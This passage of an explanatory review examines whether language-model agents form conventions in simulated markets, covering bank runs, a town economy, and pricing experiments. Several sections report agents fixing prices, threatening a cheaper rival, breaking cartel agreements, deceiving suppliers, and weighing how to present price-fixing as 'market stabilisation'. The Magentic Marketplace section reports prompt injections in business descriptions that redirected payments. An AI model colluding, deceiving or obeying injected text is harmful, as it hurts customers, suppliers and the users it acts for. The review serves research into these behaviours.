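Bansal and colleagues describe the result as an advantage for speed over quality, but they don't report how much better a later offer would have to be before an agent waited for it. If the three proposals were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. The losses with longer lists are better evidence of harm, although poor searching also contributed to them.

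### From a buyer's habit to a market's rule

When most buyers take the first acceptable offer, sellers can earn more by answering quickly than by cutting prices. Suppose that 90 of every 100 buyers do this and the other ten wait for the cheapest offer. A seller that makes £10 on each sale and always answers first earns £900. A slower seller that cuts its price by £2 wins only the ten who compare offers, and earns £80. Sellers that notice this will spend money on answering faster and stop offering discounts. The fastest seller can also raise its price, as long as the offer remains acceptable.

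The economist Peter Diamond described in 1971 how a market can end up with high prices without any collusion between sellers. If getting a second quote costs each buyer even a little, sellers have no reason to undercut one another, and all of them can charge what a monopolist would. Buyers then have no reason to compare, because every quote is the same.

At that point, the habit of accepting the first offer would sustain itself. Buyers would accept it because they expected every seller to charge the same, and sellers would keep prices high because they expected buyers not to look further. A market in which buyers compared offers and sellers competed for them could also sustain itself, if comparing offers were easy enough.

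Magentic Marketplace can't show whether this would happen, because Bansal and colleagues kept the market static, so sellers had no chance to learn from earlier sales and adapt. Microsoft says it plans to study markets that change over time. The buyers' assistants did share a habit of accepting early, which conflicted with their prompts to find the lowest price that met every requirement. But nothing suggests that any of them accepted early because of what it expected others to do.

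A further experiment could give sellers a record of which proposals won and let them choose their prices and how much to spend on speed. If the sellers began to compete on speed, the researchers could replace some buyers with ones that always compare three offers. If the sellers were responding to buyers' behaviour, they should then start cutting prices again.

Adaptive sellers might also learn to deceive. Bansal and colleagues put prompt injections in some businesses' descriptions. When agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b or Qwen3-4b, these injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

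### A town that rarely changed its prices

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) placed 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 priced menu items. The agents could work shifts, buy food, pay one another and talk. Those that owned businesses could also set prices and wages. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B and covered two simulated weeks.

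The researchers started 98 runs and kept 91. They dropped six because the model made tool calls that the server rejected, and one because it had slightly fewer tourists than the minimum they had set in advance. A ledger tracked every rupee. At each of 41,328 hourly checks, the recorded total exactly matched the sum of the agents' balances, and a second program recalculated the main results from the raw records. Accounting errors are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

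In different runs, tourists arrived at a rate of 0.5, 2 or 6 an hour. The table compares the lowest rate with the highest.

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that made a sale | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
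| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

Revenue rose because more businesses made sales and each sold more. Wages barely changed, and the differences in wages and repricing were small enough to be due to chance. As a share of revenue, wages fell from 90 to 20 per cent, so the businesses kept most of the extra money.

Agents that received money directly also kept most of it. In one set of runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7 per cent of it after 311 simulated hours. The agents spent 3 to 4 per cent of the money according to two estimates, whereas studies of people typically find 20 to 50 per cent.

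### Neglect or norm?

A norm against raising prices when tourists arrive would explain the town's prices only if owners considered a change and decided against it because of how others would react. Real shopkeepers sometimes hold back for fear of angering customers or losing them to a neighbour. An observer who saw only the menus might infer such a norm without knowing whether the owners had considered a change.

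The record points to a simpler explanation, which is that agents rarely thought about their prices. They used the price-setting tool about 18 times in a run, out of roughly 28,000 tool calls. An owner that never thinks about its prices leaves them unchanged whatever its neighbours do. Regmi and colleagues add that the simulation's design also makes menu prices sticky, since every item starts with a price that stays in force until someone changes it. They say they haven't separated the effect of this design from the agents' neglect of the tool.

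The figure of 0.3 per cent also needs a better denominator, because only some of the 100 agents owned a business and most of the 762 businesses may have had no agent that could change their prices. If all 100 agents had owned one business each, they would have controlled about 540 menu items. The 11 to 13 items repriced in a typical run would be about 2 per cent of those, and a higher share if there were fewer owners. Prices would still have been very stable, but less so than 0.3 per cent suggests.

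Agents in the town were also slow to respond to feedback in general. Invitations to talk failed between 94 and 97 per cent of the time, usually because the software limited how many conversations an agent could join. The agents received thousands of error messages explaining this limit but kept sending invitations at much the same rate. It is therefore unlikely that they kept prices fixed out of regard for their neighbours' expectations.

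Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but didn't test this. A similar reminder about prices would help separate the two explanations. If prices rose as soon as owners were reminded, neglect would have been the cause. If owners considered an increase and still refused, researchers could have a few businesses raise their prices and see whether the rest followed.

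### Longer runs, another model and no memory

The researchers also varied the length of the run, the model and the agents' memory. They report the effects on wealth and tool use, but not on repricing, so these tests are only indirect evidence of why the menus stayed fixed.

The agents' wealth ranking hardly changed over two weeks. The correlation between their starting and final ranks was 0.964, where 1 means no change. It was 0.832 over 12 weeks and 0.752 over 26. The 12-week figure comes from four runs and the 26-week figure from only one, but every 12-week run showed more movement than any two-week run. A pattern that looks fixed after two weeks may therefore be changing slowly, and the same could be true of prices.

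Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with GPT-OSS-20b changed every outcome the researchers compared. Median wealth fell by 22.9 per cent, and the share of agents that moved between wealth bands rose by 62.4 per cent. Some of these changes may reflect differences in competence more than in economic inclination, because economic actions, such as buying food, failed more than twice as often.

Removing the tools for writing, searching and reflecting on memories had no detectable effect on any economic outcome, though with only six matched pairs of runs, the test could have missed a modest effect. In the naming game, by contrast, agents reached agreement by drawing on a record of past encounters. If the town's agents behaved much the same without the memory tools, their economic behaviour probably came more from the model than from customs they had learned from one another.

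### Bank runs

Neither the early acceptance nor the fixed prices clearly depended on what agents expected of others. Bank-run scenarios are designed so that these expectations matter. A bank keeps most of its money in long-term assets, which it has to sell at a loss if many depositors withdraw at once. Depositors who would otherwise leave their money in therefore have reason to withdraw if they expect others to.

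Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 depositors, each holding about one unit of money. A depositor gets 1.000 per unit for withdrawing, or 1.114 for staying to the end if the bank survives. The bank starts with 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 of assets, which pay 1.131 per unit if it keeps them and 0.85 if it sells early. After total withdrawals of *w*, it can just cover what it owes the remaining depositors when

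1.131 × [15.075 − (*w* − 1.125) / 0.85] = 1.114 × (15 − *w*)

The solution is *w* ≈ 8.48, so the bank fails once somewhat more than half the money has gone. If it fails just past that point, the depositors who stayed get about 0.84 per unit. Staying is then better only for a depositor who thinks the bank has at least about a 60 per cent chance of surviving.

The researchers tested seven recent models, with one model playing all 15 depositors in each episode. The depositors couldn't communicate. Each saw the bank's position at the end of the previous round and gave a probability of withdrawing, which the software used to draw the decision at random. The bank failed in 77 per cent of episodes. It failed every time with four of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and never with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model played only five episodes, so even if the bank failed in all five,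 its true survival rate with that model could be up to about 43 per cent.

Agents reported their decisions as a probability of withdrawing in each round, which may have made failure more likely. The game lasted up to 12 rounds, and withdrawn money didn't return. If every depositor reported 7 per cent in each round, 58 per cent of them would be gone by the end (1 − 0.93¹² = 0.58), which is enough to make the bank fail. An agent might give such a figure to mean it was almost sure to stay. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the average reported probability rose towards 53 per cent as the episodes went on.

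Fu and colleagues then let depositors form a coalition whose members locked in their deposits, and the bank's survival rate rose from 23 to 74 per cent of episodes. Depositors who hadn't committed also became calmer, reporting probabilities of around 20 per cent. In a version where the bank asked for commitments, one depositor said it was staying because others had committed and nobody had withdrawn.

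This is some evidence that agents' choices depend on what they expect of others, but there are other possible explanations. Locked deposits also leave the bank in a better state, and outsiders learned the size of a coalition only if its members voted to announce it, so an uncommitted depositor may have stayed because the bank looked healthy. The prompt also told depositors that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk", so the researchers' wording prompted part of their reaction to one another. That wording didn't determine the outcome, since DeepSeek agents read the same sentence and kept the bank from failing.

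The instructions played a larger part in an earlier study, *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026), which simulated three banks based on the American banking crisis of March 2023, each with 50 depositors. Depositors running on GPT-4.1-mini saw the bank's finances, the last round's withdrawals and short posts from other depositors. In the main simulation, the banks modelled on Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic failed, while a regional bank survived after losing 6 per cent of its deposits.

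That matches the order of events in 2023, but the researchers had scripted part of the first two banks' troubles, and the detailed results with language models come from a single run. In the published prompt for a single bank, the researchers tell agents that they are "more likely to withdraw" if their neighbours are worried or many people withdrew in the last round. Agents that followed this instruction would produce a cascade without forming expectations of their own. When Rajan and Ruaño replaced the language model with a simple formula, the banks failed in the same order, which suggests that the simulation's design largely determined the outcome.

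Even a bank run caused entirely by expectations would not be a convention as defined here. Mass withdrawal and mass waiting can each sustain themselves, but every depositor is better off if they all wait, whereas the letters Q and M had equal payoffs. Each simulation also started afresh, so agents couldn't apply what they had learned at one bank to the next. Depositors would have to remember earlier scares to develop a custom of waiting, or of withdrawing at the first bad sign.

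### Payments between banks

Banks that pay one another also have to guess when the others will pay. In many interbank systems, each payment goes through individually and immediately, so the payer must have the money at that moment. If two banks owe each other £10 million, each would prefer to receive the other's payment first and use it to fund its own. If both wait, both payments stall. A group of banks could end up paying early in the day or holding back until the afternoon.

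Language-model agents could in principle develop such a custom, but testing for one requires several agents that can respond to one another's delays. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), the economists Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai tested a single agent as a bank's cash manager. The scenario included the other banks' payments, so no other agent could react if this one delayed its own.

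## Price coordination among selling agents

A seller setting a price, like a bank deciding when to pay, has to guess how others will respond. Researchers know more about sellers because they have run experiments in which several pricing agents share a market and react to one another over many rounds. Prices in these experiments often stayed above the competitive level, but the reason is harder to establish.

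### Why repetition can keep prices high

In Bertrand competition, sellers of identical goods each set a price and the cheapest gets all the customers. Suppose five sellers each pay £40 for a lamp and charge £60. Any of them can take the whole market by charging £59, another can respond with £58, and they have a reason to keep undercutting each other until the price is close to £40. The theory predicts this price if the sellers compete only once.

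Repetition changes the calculation, because a seller that cuts its price today may face lower prices tomorrow. Suppose that *n* equal sellers keep to a high price and share a joint profit of Π each round. If anyone undercuts, they all charge the competitive price from then on and earn nothing. Let *δ* be each seller's discount factor, as in Rubinstein's bargaining model. A seller that keeps to the high price earns

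Π/*n* + *δ*Π/*n* + *δ*²Π/*n* + … = Π / [*n*(1 − *δ*)]

A seller that undercuts by a penny earns about Π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is at least as good when

Π / [*n*(1 − *δ*)] ≥ Π, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

With five sellers and a joint profit of 1,000 a round, each earns 200, while a seller that undercuts the others earns about 1,000 once. If *δ* is 0.8, a steady 200 a round is worth 200 / 0.2 = 1,000, so the seller breaks even. If *δ* is 0.7, it is worth only 667, so the seller does better by undercutting. The threshold for *δ* rises from 0.5 with two sellers to 0.875 with eight, so larger groups should find it harder to keep prices high. The argument also assumes that no seller knows which round will be the last. If sellers knew, nothing would deter a price cut in that round, so nothing would deter one in the round before it, and so on back to the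 start.

The joint profit Π cancels out of the condition, so sellers patient enough to sustain £60 could also sustain £50, or compete at £40. The theory allows any of these prices, so a convention could determine which one the sellers use. One price earns all five sellers the most, which gives them a reason to choose it. But sellers that don't know how demand responds to price can't calculate it, and may settle on a round number or the first price someone suggests.

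To compare markets with different goods and costs, economists place the observed profit on a scale between competition and monopoly:

Index = (*π* − *π*_C) / (*π*_M − *π*_C)

Here *π* is the average profit per seller, *π*_C is the profit each would earn in one-round competition, and *π*_M is the profit each would earn if a single owner set all the prices. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly pricing. If the 1,000 in the example is the monopoly profit, *π*_M is 200 and *π*_C is 0, so an average profit of 120 gives an index of 0.6.

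### How sellers can arrive at the same price

A high index doesn't show how the sellers arrived at their prices. If all five lamp sellers charge £60, they may have exchanged messages and agreed on that price. This is explicit collusion, which competition law in most countries forbids. In tacit collusion, the sellers have no agreement, but each keeps its price up because it expects to lose more from the others' retaliation than it would gain from a price cut. The sellers may also be setting their prices without considering each other. If each adds 50 per cent to its £40 cost, they all charge £60.

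Experimenters can test these explanations by changing the market. Closing the message channel should prevent an agreement that depends on messages. If one seller cuts its price to £50, sellers that set prices by adding 50 per cent to their cost will stay at £60. A seller that cuts its price in response may be punishing the first or just competing with it. Showing tacit collusion therefore requires evidence that sellers pass up the short-term profit from a price cut because they expect rivals to cut prices in response.

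Always matching the lowest listed price is a borderline case of price coordination. An agent can follow this rule without expecting anything of its rivals. But if every seller follows it and matches any cut before a customer buys, no seller gains by cutting its price, so prices can stay wherever they started.

### Two sellers that see only prices

Early work on price coordination used Q-learning, in which a program learns the value of each action by trial and error. According to the review in *Institutional AI* (2026), independent Q-learning sellers can reach prices above the competitive level without communicating. However, they need long training, which makes them less practical for real businesses.

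*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language-model agents would do the same without special training. In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each saw its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and the plans and insights it had written for itself in the previous period. The agents couldn't exchange messages and weren't told that their competitor was a program.

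The two products differed slightly, so the cheaper seller didn't win every customer. If *u* = *e*^(4(2 − *p*)) for a seller charging a price *p*, the first seller's sales were

*q*₁ = 100 × *u*₁ / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + 1)

where the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit cost $1. In one-round competition both sellers would charge $1.47 and earn 22.29 a period, while a monopolist that owned both would charge $1.92 and earn 33.75 on each product. (The runs used three currency scales, and these figures put them all on the same one.)

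The formula shows what an agent gives up by not undercutting. If both charge $1.92 and one cuts its price to $1.66, its most profitable reply, its profit rises from about 34 to 41 and the other's falls to about 20. If the two then return to competition for good, the cut pays only when *δ* is below

(41 − 33.75) / (41 − 22.29) ≈ 0.39

This is lower than the 0.5 for two sellers of identical goods, mainly because a cut wins fewer customers when the products differ.

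Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority. The "profit" prompt then told agents to explore different strategies but avoid actions that undermine profitability. The "undercutting" prompt allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Agents with the profit prompt ended up earning close to the monopoly profit, and in some runs charged more than a monopolist would. Agents with the undercutting prompt charged less, but still well above the competitive price.

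For three of the experiments, the table gives averages over the last 50 periods and the index calculated from those averages. The third prompt is discussed below.

| Model and prompt | Average price | Average profit | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | $1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt that prefers earlier profit | $1.69 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | $1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |

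The GPT-5.2 result comes from a repetition in February 2026, two years after the original experiment. The newer model still charged more than the competitive price, but with the same profit prompt it earned clearly less than GPT-4 had. Its median profit was 29.19 (an index of 0.60), so a few poor runs probably pulled down the average. Fish and colleagues also report that a follow-up study found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in other models, including Claude and Gemini. They ran both studies themselves, so neither is an independent replication.

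In a 2024 experiment that *Institutional AI* set out to replicate, language-model firms with lasting memories of past rounds chose how much of several goods to produce instead of setting prices. Although the firms couldn't communicate directly, they came to specialise in different goods, which divided the market among them.

### What keeps the two sellers from cutting prices

The agents' written plans give some evidence of their expectations. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned price wars. They measured similarity in meaning and found that 221 of these were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. Agents with the profit prompt charged more and wrote about 60 per cent of these sentences.

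A model's stated reasons may not drive its choices, so the researchers tested whether what an agent wrote in its plan affected its prices. They went back to an early period of a completed run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were about 4 cents higher than in the original runs, a difference of roughly 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

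Each trial also erased the agent's notes on what it had learned, which could have affected the price. But the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions even though the researchers erased the notes in both cases, so the content of the plan must have mattered. The first result is among the better evidence in this field that an agent's expectation about a rival can change the price it sets. The effect is small, though, and explicit mentions of price wars were rare. The researchers describe concern about price wars as one contributing factor.

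The evidence for actual retaliation is weaker. In runs with the profit prompt, when the competitor's price was one dollar lower, the agent's price in the next period was about 10 cents lower, controlling for the agent's own previous price. With the undercutting prompt, it was about 2 cents lower. Fish and colleagues interpret these responses as consistent with rewards and punishments that fade over several periods.

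Punishment on this scale would leave undercutting profitable. Suppose one seller cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 and kept it there. Based on the average response with the profit prompt, its rival would eventually cut its own price by about 5 cents, to $1.87. Even then, the first seller would earn about 39 a period, up from 34. The average could hide a much stronger reaction to large cuts, but these figures suggest that prices stayed high because agents didn't try large cuts, not because they learned that rivals punished undercutting.

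Lack of exploration is therefore a plausible alternative explanation to tacit collusion. The profit prompt included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and an agent could follow it by staying with any price that had worked so far. GPT-4 was able to find a good price when it was the only seller in a market, coming close to the most profitable price within 100 periods in all three test runs. But finding out how a rival will respond to a price cut is harder than finding the best price alone.

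In another experiment, Fish and colleagues paired an agent using the profit prompt with one using the undercutting prompt. Both still charged more than the competitive price, and the agent with the undercutting prompt earned more. The agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did when both agents had that prompt, which rules out a fixed mark-up that ignores the competitor. However, a competitive seller would also have lowered its price against a cheaper rival.

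### Price floors and price matching

In the study that included the software dispute, Anthropic ran a Bertrand pricing game with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to coordinate almost at once. In round 1, one agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

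With eight sellers, the threshold for *δ* is 0.875. Coordination is easier than the formula implies for agents that can talk, because they can agree on one of the many sustainable prices instead of finding it by trial and error. The formula still applies after they agree, since each seller can gain by breaking the agreement. Anthropic doesn't report how often sellers broke their agreements or how long the price floors lasted.

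The agents in these experiments also matched one another's prices to the penny when the researchers removed every direct channel between them but left prices visible on a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion, but Bertrand competition also predicts identical prices when sellers have identical costs. For example, if the wholesale price was 10 and every agent charged 10.01, their prices would match and they would earn almost nothing.

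Whether the matching was collusive depends on the price level, and Anthropic gives no prices or profits from which to calculate the index. If the agents matched one another well above cost, the board may have helped, because a seller gains little from posting a price cut when the other agents respond quickly. Starting one group at a high price and another near cost would help show whether matching simply preserves the starting price. The agents might also have priced alike because copies of one model tend to make similar choices.

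### An auction with an optional chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which three buyers and three sellers traded through sealed bids and asks for eight rounds. Each matched pair traded at the midpoint between their bid and ask. Agents could choose to message one another through a channel that the prompt compared to WhatsApp, and the prompt didn't suggest what to discuss.

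Sellers running on 13 models proposed minimum asks, urged one another not to undercut, and in some games took turns winning the best trades. One GPT-4o seller worked out that its ask of $70 and a buyer's bid of $93 would give a price of $81.50, the midpoint. Under this pricing rule, as in bargaining, a seller can get a higher price by inflating its ask. Agreeing on a minimum ask reduces the risk that another seller will win the buyer with a lower ask.

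The language model o3, which was also one of the models tested, read the game logs and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19 per cent with Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent with Grok 4. These figures reflect o3's assessment of the agents' conduct, though the post treats them as evidence of cartels. The post doesn't report a check by human readers or compare prices with and without the channel. A message that proposes a floor of $70 shows that an agent tried to coordinate, but not that the other sellers complied or that buyers paid more.

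The score also covers several kinds of behaviour. In games where sellers could not message each other, some arranged trades with individual buyers instead. A Claude Opus 4 seller repeatedly agreed to ask $40 if a buyer bid $64, so that they would trade at $52. That may break the rules of a sealed auction and shut out rivals, but it is closer to private bargaining than to a price floor among sellers. A DeepSeek R1 seller received the maximum score for a similar arrangement after telling the buyer that they would "undercut others".

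The post acknowledges that the experiment is a simplified game described in professional trading language, with unrealistic features such as midpoint pricing. Every participant was a language model, with no simple programmed traders for comparison. The instructions may also have encouraged the agents to ignore the law. They described an agent as functioning "solely as an execution algorithm" and placed risk checks outside its remit, which could suggest that someone else was responsible for compliance.

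### Vending machines at one location

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI-testing company Andon Labs, a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another and trade goods. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, which makes the market similar to Bertrand competition.

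Price coordination appeared in February 2026, when, as Futurism reported, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs and the press have since described several more rounds:

| Month in 2026 | Models | Price coordination |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 and rivals | Opus 4.8 joined agreements and raised its main drink prices by about 34% in one case |
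| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Over five games, only Fable 5 proposed agreements; Opus 4.8 accepted some and GPT-5.5 none |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined agreements in all six games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

Opus 4.8 openly threatened a competitor that charged less than the agreed price. It wrote that the other sellers had deeper reserves and would outlast the competitor in a price war, then asked it to restore its prices. The theory of repeated competition depends on this kind of threat to enforce agreed prices. Andon Labs says that the model made such threats frequently.

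The July games show how an agreement can fail without a credible threat. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Water sales at Opus 5's machine fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also charged $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to penalise Opus 5.

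Matching a one-cent cut only slightly punishes the seller that made it. Suppose the three machines together sell 30 bottles a day. At the agreed price, each sells ten and earns $6.50. A seller that cuts to $2.14 sells all 30 on the first day and earns $19.20, then returns to ten bottles and $6.40 a day once the others match. It gains $12.70 on the first day and loses ten cents a day afterwards, so the gain would take 127 days to disappear. Agents that only match a cut therefore give one another a reason to make the next one. If all three sellers had instead priced at cost permanently after a cut, that would have deterred it as long as *δ* was at least about two thirds, the threshold for three sellers.

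Opus 5 broke 11 agreements over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. The sellers' promises didn't reliably predict their prices, which fits poorly with a stable convention. Breaking more agreements wasn't clearly more profitable either. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 made $11,182 in the competition, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as the model's average when it ran a machine alone.

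Comparisons between models are based on few games. In a separate set of business simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because its emails were more than twice as likely to be about coordination.

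Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion in September, but this finding is also uncertain. A group of models that colluded in half its games would have about a 6 per cent chance of not colluding in any of four. Even so, the result shows that price coordination isn't inevitable when capable agents compete and can talk. All three models deceived their suppliers, so the lack of collusion was not a sign of general honesty.

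The models' awareness of the test complicates these results further. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later in the same run considered presenting it as market stabilisation. Opus 4.8 went ahead with coordination in one case after reasoning that the simulation's rules didn't appear to forbid it, and declined in another because the rules might forbid it. An agent that thinks it is playing a game may be responding to what it believes the game allows, and could behave differently in a real business.

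### Does the instruction to maximise profit script the outcome?

The agents in all these experiments had instructions to make money, and Andon Labs told its agents to do whatever it took to maximise their final balance. A critic could argue that agents who set high prices were simply following these instructions, so the behaviour isn't emergent.

The instruction gives agents a motive, as the reward for matching did in the naming game, but doesn't specify how to set prices. An agent can pursue profit by undercutting its rivals, as expected in one-round competition. In the LessWrong auctions, the share of games that o3 judged seriously illegal differed by a factor of four between models with the same goal. In the June vending games, GPT-5.5 refused every proposal to fix prices and still finished ahead of Fable 5. The profit goal alone can't explain these differences, which come from the models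 or from how the games developed.

Smaller changes in wording do have a large effect, as the profit and undercutting prompts showed. The undercutting prompt seems to have worked by emphasising that a lower price sells more, rather than by giving agents new information. Only that prompt stated this, but when Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether it was true, those with either prompt said yes in all 20 trials.

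To test whether the phrase "in the long run" encouraged collusion, the researchers also changed the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should make a patient strategy less attractive. Prices hardly changed, as the table above shows, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that even an instruction to care less about the future led the model to reason about it more. The agents clearly weren't applying the formula for *δ*, but the prompt still asked for profits over many periods, so they still had reason to consider the future.

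Changing the emphasis of the prompt had a much larger effect in an auction experiment that Fish and colleagues ran. Two bidders repeatedly competed for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's value and leave no profit. If the bidders instead kept their bids close to zero and won equally often, each would earn about half the item's value on average. When the prompt included a note that lower winning bids are more profitable, bidders earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, an index of 0.23. When it included a note that higher bids win more often, they earned 0.6 per cent, an index of about 0.01. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority, so this goal was not enough to produce collusion.

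These tests show that prompts can raise, lower or nearly eliminate the effect without mentioning collusion. A business owner could therefore unintentionally choose a prompt that leads to high prices. Asking the model may not reveal the risk. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* proposes a more direct test: adding to the prompt a firm rule against coordinating prices, then seeing whether agents obey it or look for a way around it.

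## How researchers detect and classify emergent conventions

Eight sellers may post identical prices because they agreed on the price, because they learned to expect it of one another, or because they are copies of one model that would have chosen it anyway. The listings alone don't show which explanation is right, so researchers list what the prompts and the protocol dictate, log every message and action, and look for a regularity in the log. They then compare it with baseline runs without the supposed cause, and test whether an intervention changes the agents' behaviour. Most studies so far include only some of these steps.

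### From a log to a regularity

The first step is to list what the prompt and protocol dictate, because nothing on that list can count as emergent. In AgenticPay, for instance, the prompts asked for a "reasonably balanced" deal, so they partly dictated a middling price. The list should also cover the surrounding software, such as the counters in Agora that determined when agents would consider a new format.

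To find out what an agent expected of its partners, researchers need to log the full prompt it read and its reply, as well as the trades. Even an accurate ledger, like the one in the simulated town, doesn't show why owners didn't change their prices.

After spotting a regularity, a researcher has to state it in a form that the data could contradict, such as "sellers answer an offer in the item field with a price within £1 of the midpoint". A researcher who tests 100 such statements on random data at the 5% significance level will accept about five by chance. To guard against this, researchers can search for patterns in half of the runs and test them on the other half. They can also register their hypotheses before collecting the data, as *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) did for an experiment on how often agents agree without any contact.

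### Agents without contact

Eighteen of 30 agents named their code branch "mvp-game-loop", but researchers need a baseline from isolated agents to judge whether this reflects a convention. If an agent on its own picks that name with probability 0.6, the expected number of matches is 30 × 0.6 = 18 even without a convention. The standard deviation is √(30 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 2.7, so any count from 13 to 23 would be unremarkable. If the probability is only 0.2, the expected number is 6, and a count of 18 or more would occur by chance about twice in a million experiments.

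Anthropic doesn't report the isolated rate, but it attributes the match to the agents' similarity. Its other examples support that reading. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in different runs have no contact, so a recurring title almost certainly comes from the model. In another experiment, agents had to create something impressive, and over half of them built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could discuss who would build what, but they still chose similar projects and ran into similar failures.

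Ballestero and colleagues measured how much agreement to expect from agents that never meet. They put 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, to 16 models and 301 people. One version asked only for a valid answer. A second offered a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third offered a reward for giving a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times in each version, with no memory of its other answers. If *m*ᵣ of *N* answers are *r*, the chance that two randomly drawn answers match is

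Σᵣ (*m*ᵣ / *N*) × (*m*ᵣ − 1) / (*N* − 1)

| | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |

In the same formula, the shared branch name contributes 18/30 × 17/29, or about 35 per cent. Copies of one model agreed on cities and colours more often than that, although they had no reason to match. The comparison is rough because there are more possible branch names than colours, but it makes the 18 matches look much less surprising.

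The reward for matching also changed the models' answers. When the question asked for a positive number, 1 made up 5.8 per cent of answers without a reward and 78.8 per cent with one. The models therefore did more than repeat a favourite answer, even though none of them had learned anything from a partner. A researcher who compared traders in a market with isolated agents that had no reason to match would wrongly attribute this increase to contact, so a better baseline is isolated agents that are offered the same reward.

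Some of the increase may have come from the wording, because the prompts that offered a reward also told the models to think thoroughly and the neutral prompt did not. But both reward prompts contained that instruction, and agreement was 72 per cent under one and 27 per cent under the other. Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, was an exception. Its copies agreed 92 per cent of the time with no reward, 92 per cent when rewarded for matching and 93 per cent when rewarded for differing, which is consistent with a fixed habit.

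Similar habits can be harmful when agents need to do different things. In the overloaded job queue described earlier, Anthropic's agents had set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. They would have done better to take turns, but each responded to the shortage in the same way. An observer might see constant polling as a norm, although each agent would have gained if the others had stopped.

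### Reshuffled partners, new labels and mixed models

Isolated agents can't haggle, so researchers need a different baseline for bargaining habits. One option is to shuffle the bids in the log. Suppose a seller's counteroffer falls midway between its asking price and the buyer's bid in 80 of 100 negotiations over similar lamps. A researcher can pair each counteroffer with a bid from another negotiation and count the midway cases again. If the count stays near 80, the seller may be quoting much the same price to everyone. If it drops to 12, the seller was responding to each buyer's bid.

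Researchers can also move live agents to new partners to distinguish a market-wide convention from a private arrangement between two agents. Only the market-wide convention should still work after the move. The cooperative agents that Cao and colleagues trained with five partners would probably have failed this test, because each pair used its symbols differently.

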